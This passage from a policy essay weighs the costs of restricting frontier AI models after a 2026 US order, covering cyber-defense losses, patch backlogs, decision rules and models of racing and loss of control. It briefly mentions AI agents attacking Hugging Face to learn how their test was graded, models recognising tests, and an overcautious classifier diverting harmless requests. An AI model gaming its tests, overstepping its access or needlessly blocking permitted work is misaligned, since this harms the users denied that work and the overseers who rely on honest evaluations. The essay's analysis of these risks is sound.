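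A developer could train a model just below the size at which California's AI law applies, just as some French firms stop at 49 employees to avoid rules that start at 50. The companies whose models worry governments most are probably too far above the threshold to do this, so any incentive to stay below it would mainly affect smaller rivals.

AI rules could also redirect research towards safety. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. No law required this, but a law that did would probably slow some other work. A study that counted only new models and products would include that slowdown but not the improvement in safeguards.

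### What defenders lost in June

The June order was meant to protect national security, but it also restricted the NSA's access to Mythos. Defense One, citing anonymous sources, reports that some of the agency's analysts learned they would lose access, and that its red teams lost it too because their permission came through Glasswing. One source said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions.

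The earlier model, Mythos Preview, had been helping Glasswing's other members. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest software release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. A bank had used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

If members could return to Mythos Preview in June, they lost only what Mythos 5 added, after three days of access to it. If they lost both models, the loss was much larger, especially for foreign members, who had to wait longer than many American ones. No public figures show how many attacks or unrepaired flaws resulted from the shutdown.

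### The cost of a cautious classifier

The classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return sends more harmless coding requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic has not said what share of harmless requests it diverts. If the share were 5%, the classifier would affect about as many harmless requests in a year as an 18-day shutdown, since 5% of 365 days is about 18 days. The diversions would continue for as long as Anthropic used the classifier, including on later models.

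The restrictions may have reduced use of Fable 5 even after it returned. In Hua's data, 82% of the Fable 5 group's work named that model in the three days before the shutdown, but only 27% did in the two weeks after it returned. The classifier may have driven some people away, or they may have stopped trusting that the model would remain available. But Anthropic also changed its terms. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, and after that they needed separate usage credits. Some people may also have found Opus 4.8 good enough.

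Professional defenders can avoid some of these blocks. In October, Anthropic merged its access programmes into three tiers for vetted defenders, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may have less time to apply than a professional.

### Thousands of flaws waiting for a repair

Finding a software flaw improves security only if someone repairs it, and repairs have fallen far behind. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), another 4,866 flaws had been reported to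 the software's maintainers.

Anthropic's dashboard, updated on the same day as the ledger VulnCheck used, lists 629 flaws as patched by maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). This is more than the ledger lists, so the two evidently count fixes differently. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with those from May, which Openwall (2026) preserved in a post.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
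|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled. Both figures are approximate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered some of its November figures after finding that many reports were duplicates.

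These figures cover only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and repair flaws in their own products without this work appearing in the figures. The programme has therefore probably done more good than VulnCheck's count suggests.

Possible flaws also wait for review before they reach the maintainers. By October, Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company has since sent many reports to maintainers without an independent check, which leaves some of the checking to them. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports.

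AI can also help repair software flaws, but not yet reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom blocked every attack route without also changing how the program worked. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause unfixed. These cases were unusually hard, so the models might do better on simpler ones.

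Because of the backlog, a short pause in finding flaws does less harm. Between May and November, maintainers patched about three a day of the flaws Anthropic had reported. At that rate, the 1,499 already waiting in May would have taken more than a year to patch, so maintainers would still have had work throughout an 18-day shutdown. The pause would have done more harm at a company like Oracle, which can repair its own products as fast as it finds flaws.

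The backlog makes the cautious classifier more harmful, though, because defenders are behind on repairs and debugging is part of repairing software. When the classifier blocks a maintainer's harmless request, Opus 4.8 takes over, and Mierczuk and colleagues found that it often only partly fixed difficult flaws. Nobody has published the same test for Fable 5, so it is unclear how much better its patches would have been.

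Unrepaired flaws also strengthen the case for delaying a powerful model's public release, because an attacker with a similar model could find some of the same 4,458 flaws before anyone patches them. A delay would help most if developers and governments used it to pay for more reviewers and maintainers, since finding more flaws would do little by itself.

### Uncertainty about the next order

The June settlement lets the Commerce Department reimpose its controls, so companies that build products on Anthropic's models have to plan for another shutdown even if it never happens.

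SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* quotes Chris Newton-Smith, who runs the software company IO, asking what it means when a tool a business depends on "can be switched off overnight". The June order gave companies no chance to write their contracts around it. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, says export controls on products such as computer chips generally allow this because they set out the restrictions in advance.

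Some of the resulting precautions may be worthwhile anyway. A company that keeps a second model ready can also cope if its main supplier has a technical failure. But it has to pay to test and maintain both models, and a small firm may decide not to build the product at all.

Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the June restrictions but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". CyberScoop reports that he considered the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

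Apart from the Italian share prices, the evidence for this cost is mostly comments like these. It could be the largest of the costs, because it affects companies that have never been subject to an order and continues after a restriction ends. But it could be small if most firms treat what happened in June as a one-off. Surveys of how companies choose AI suppliers, or a comparison of contracts signed before and after the order, would help settle this.

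A government can reduce this uncertainty by publishing what would trigger an order and what would end it, and it would still be able to act quickly. But the French labour rules suggest that firms can stop just short of a limit when they know exactly where it lies.

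## How to weigh a false alarm against a miss

A regulator who receives a risk signal does not know whether the danger is real and can only estimate the losses a restriction would cause. The simplest way to decide is to compare those losses with the harm the restriction would prevent on average.

### A simple rule

The comparison needs four numbers:

- p, the probability that the danger is real
- L, the loss if the danger is real and nobody restricts the model
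- e, the share of that loss that the restriction would prevent
- C, the cost of the restriction, including any attacks that defenders would have stopped with the model

If the regulator leaves the model alone, the expected loss is p × L. If the regulator restricts it, people bear the cost C whether or not the danger is real, plus the part of the loss that the restriction fails to prevent. That comes to C + p × (1 − e) × L. Restricting is the better choice when this total is smaller than p × L, which simplifies to:

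p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the lowest probability at which a restriction pays, C / (e × L).

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 18 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so only about 15.5% of the flagged models would be dangerous. Most alarms would be false, even though the test is fairly accurate, because harmless models are so much more common.

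Suppose the loss L is 20 and the cost of the restriction C is 1, perhaps in billions of dollars. If the restriction would prevent half of the loss (e = 0.5), it is worth imposing when the probability of danger is above 10%, so the regulator should restrict a flagged model even though the alarm is probably false. If the restriction would prevent only a tenth of the loss (e = 0.1) because attackers can turn to rivals' models, it is worth imposing only above 50%, and the regulator should leave the flagged model alone.

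If e is below 0.05, the restriction does more harm than it could prevent, so even proof of the danger would not justify it. Anthropic argued something similar against the June 2026 order, saying that weaker models could write the same exploit. Officials believed the jailbreak unlocked abilities that no rival had, which would make e much larger. The two sides could have disagreed about the order even if they agreed on the probability of an attack.

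If a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, also flagged the model, the probability would rise from 15.5% to 62%, which would justify a restriction even when e is 0.1. The second test adds much less if it can fail for the same reason as the first, for instance because the model recognises both as tests.

Regulators can also choose measures short of suspending a model. Suppose the danger would cause a loss of 20. Suspension prevents half of that loss and costs 1, while a new classifier prevents 40% of it and costs 0.1. If the probability of the danger is 15.5%, suspension has an expected net benefit of 0.55 and the classifier has one of 1.14, so the regulator should ask for the classifier. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes graded limits for the models that developers use internally, based on the rule that banks with riskier assets must hold more capital.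 A model would face tighter limits if experts had spent less time attacking it. An hour of testing with full access to the model's files might count five times as much as an hour with only ordinary access.

### Whom a restriction delays

How much of the loss a restriction prevents depends on who the attackers are. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. A state agency may be able to steal the model's files or use a rival model from abroad, while a volunteer who maintains software may have no alternative.

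Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a restricted model and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. A year after the restriction began, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute, but only 50% of the defenders would. The restriction would then have held back defenders more than the attackers it was aimed at.

Governments may still have reason to restrict some releases, because opportunistic attackers rarely have an alternative to the released model and would gain nearly the full benefit of it. In Commey's simulations, each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted downloads, performed best under some set of assumptions.

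In Commey's model, a head start for defenders works only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. OpenAI and Google each held a model back for 13 days in 2026. If defenders needed a month on average to deploy a fix, and attackers needed about a year to find a substitute, only about a third of the defenders would finish within 13 days.

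### The value of waiting

A regulator can often pause the model briefly and test it before deciding, instead of deciding at once as assumed so far. Suppose that a one-week pause costs 0.05, that little harm would happen in that week anyway, and that the test will show whether the model is dangerous. The table gives the total cost of each choice in the invented example when e is 0.5.

| | Danger is real (15.5%) | Danger is not real (84.5%) | Average |
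|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 20 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Restrict it at once | 11 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Pause, test, then decide | 11.05 | 0.05 | 1.8 |

The pause is best because the regulator avoids the full loss from a restriction whenever the alarm is false. Even when e is 0.1, pausing is slightly better than leaving the model alone, while restricting it immediately is worse. The average loss is 3.0 from pausing, 3.1 from leaving the model alone, and 3.8 from restricting it.

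When a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to choose differently later has value, as Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 (recounted in *Metis AI*, 2026). Economists call this quasi-option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, adds that waiting has this value only if a real decision remains to be made and there is a limit on what can go wrong in the meantime. A suspension with no planned test and no end date does not meet those conditions. The study also considers small pilots, which can teach a company things it would not learn by waiting. A staged release could do the same for a regulator.

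The argument for a pause is strongest before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can never pause the model after that. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 at any time, so the only reason to pause it was what attackers might do during the test. Pauses are not fully reversible either, since customers may not come back.

### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

Economists have also studied how fast a society should adopt a technology while still learning about its harms. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that a new technology makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. In their model, a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming.

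Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) conclude that if a technology might cause a disaster, society should adopt it slowly at first and speed up once it is fairly sure that no disaster will happen. An example in the published version assumes a 20% chance of disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology by then cannot stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

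Perhaps surprisingly, a more capable technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage if it goes wrong. Its benefits also keep growing for a long time, so a delay at the start loses only a small part of them.

Other assumptions would reverse these results. If every industry could switch back after a disaster, each should adopt the technology as soon as it became more productive than the old one. If the damage in an industry is smaller than the technology's benefits there, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. If early users instead discover the dangers or work out how to avoid them, some early experiments may be worthwhile.

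Their model gives little support to an emergency suspension like the one in June. In their example, 18 days without a disaster would lower the probability of one only from 20% to 19.96%. A suspension that short is useful only if somebody runs a test during it.

### Racing developers

Developers compete, so slowing one of them may achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each decide how much of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable. A developer that advances faster has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three. Each therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added risk.

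Gan takes the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

| | Chance of catastrophe |
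|---|---|
| All three developers race | 75% |
| One developer slows to the best common pace and the others respond | 57% |
| All three follow a common limit that delays them by at most 12 months | 47% |
| All three follow the common limit that is best for them jointly | 6% |

The period would last 69 months under the last of these limits. That may not be the best pace for society, because Gan leaves out what customers would lose by waiting and the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the three companies.

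Gan also finds that developers would slow to the same pace if they all immediately published everything they learned about making models more capable, since nobody could then get ahead. However, Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too.

Slowing down helps in this model only because safety researchers use the extra time to learn. If they learned nothing, a slower pace would mean more months spent with dangerous models, and even a common limit would not be worth having. The gain is also much smaller when the starting risk is lower. If the risk starts at 25% instead of 75%, the best common limit lowers it to about 4%.

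### What a regulator can promise

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a regulator overseeing a single developer promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival take the lead. The central unknown is how much safety research achieves.

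In the same scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so researchers would need to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months using all the developer's computing power, for a total of about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. It can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

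That is a bare minimum, because the developer also needs computing power to build the model. Gan describes one policy that would work if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Under this policy, the developer does only safety research for a year and then follows its original development schedule. At exactly 69%, the policy cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Between 57% and 69%, Gan cannot say whether any policy would work.

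Gan also derives when one more month of pause reduces the danger:

m × A > w

Here m is the fraction of all later danger that a month of safety research removes, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model in use for another month. At the start of the period, a month of research removes about 0.12 of danger (m × A) and w is 0.002, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. After about month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little time is left in the period for new knowledge to reduce the danger.

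Different assumptions can change when it is best to slow development and how much doing so helps. If stronger models make safety research more productive, and lessons from early models partly stop applying to later ones, the best time for a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9. If safety research achieves nothing, slower development can raise the risk. In that case, a rule that reserved most computing power for customers and safety research would add about 5 percentage points to the risk.

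These figures follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. Both of Gan's papers are about losing control of AI, a different danger from the one in Amazon's jailbreak report. Regulators can still learn from them that the case for a long slowdown depends on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

### When nobody knows the probability

The probability is usually the least reliable number in the simple rule too, because regulators have no record of 1,000 earlier models to calculate a 2% base rate from. If the true rate were 1%, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous would be 8.3% instead of 15.5%. That is below the 10% needed when e is 0.5, so the regulator should no longer restrict the model.

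The rule can still be useful, because a regulator needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Suppose experts' estimates of the base rate range from 0.5% to 5%. A flagged model then has between a 4% and a 32% chance of being dangerous. If e is 0.1, the threshold is 50%, and an immediate restriction is not justified anywhere in that range. If e is 0.5, the threshold falls inside the range, and the regulator needs better evidence. So it may learn more by asking how much harm a restriction would prevent than by arguing over the probability. Giving rival models the same task can answer part of that question in a few days.

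Very large losses are harder to handle. If L is 2,000 instead of 20 and e is 0.5, a restriction is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.1%. In the invented example, even a model that passes the test has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator would have to restrict every model. Restricting them all is reasonable only if the estimate of L is credible and C includes any disasters that the restriction might cause.

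#### Worst-case rules

Some decision rules need no probabilities. Under maximin, for example, the regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome of leaving the model alone is a loss of 20. The worst outcome of restricting it is a loss of 11 if e is 0.5 and 19 if e is 0.1, so the regulator restricts it in both cases. The objection to maximin is that the regulator would restrict the model even if the danger had only a one-in-a-million chance of being real.

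Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Restricting a harmless model causes an unnecessary loss of 1. Leaving a dangerous one alone causes a loss 9 larger than restricting it would if e is 0.5, but only 1 larger if e is 0.1. The regulator therefore restricts the model when e is 0.5 and has no reason to prefer either choice when e is 0.1. The rule gives the same answers as assuming a 50% chance that the danger is real. A regulator who uses it to avoid guessing a probability is in effect assuming 50%, which in this example is far higher than the evidence supports.

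In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo derive a more flexible worst-case rule. They assume that a company is more willing than society to gamble on its technology, that nobody can reverse the technology's expansion, and that the regulator does not know how the company learns about the danger. People learn both by waiting and by using the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from a speed limit that it adjusts as evidence arrives. A company that privately discovers a problem can still go slower than the limit. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), connects similar rules to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new technology under limits.

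The speed limit protects society when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or wants. But the regulator still has to estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful, which was the original difficulty. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. They do not think caution is always right, and say that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments seems premature in hindsight.

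#### Writing down what could go wrong

A different approach is to try to estimate the probabilities better. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that for frontier AI the problem begins before anyone estimates a probability, because nobody can list all the disasters that might happen. People also tend to assume that future disasters will only be of kinds they have already seen.

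Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal for AI on the US government's exercise in which insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one version, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and the government specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. Under the proposal, one group would write AI scenarios in similar detail, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Officials would combine the results, and the groups would repeat the process regularly.

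One group invents the disaster scenarios, and a separate group decides how likely they are. The detail in the scenarios may calm some fears and raise others. The likelihood that "AI could shut down the hospitals" is hard to judge, but a written scenario has to include which systems fail, how the attacker gets in and why nobody restores the backups. An underwriter can then assess how likely each step is.

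The main objection is that, without records of AI disasters, the underwriters' figures could make guesses look like measurements. A vivid story can also seem more probable than it is. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove the deepest uncertainty, because scenario writers will not imagine every disaster. Before July 2026, a scenario team might well have described criminals using an AI model to break into a technology company, but it would have been much less likely to describe hundreds of AI agents attacking Hugging Face to find out how a computer was grading their test.
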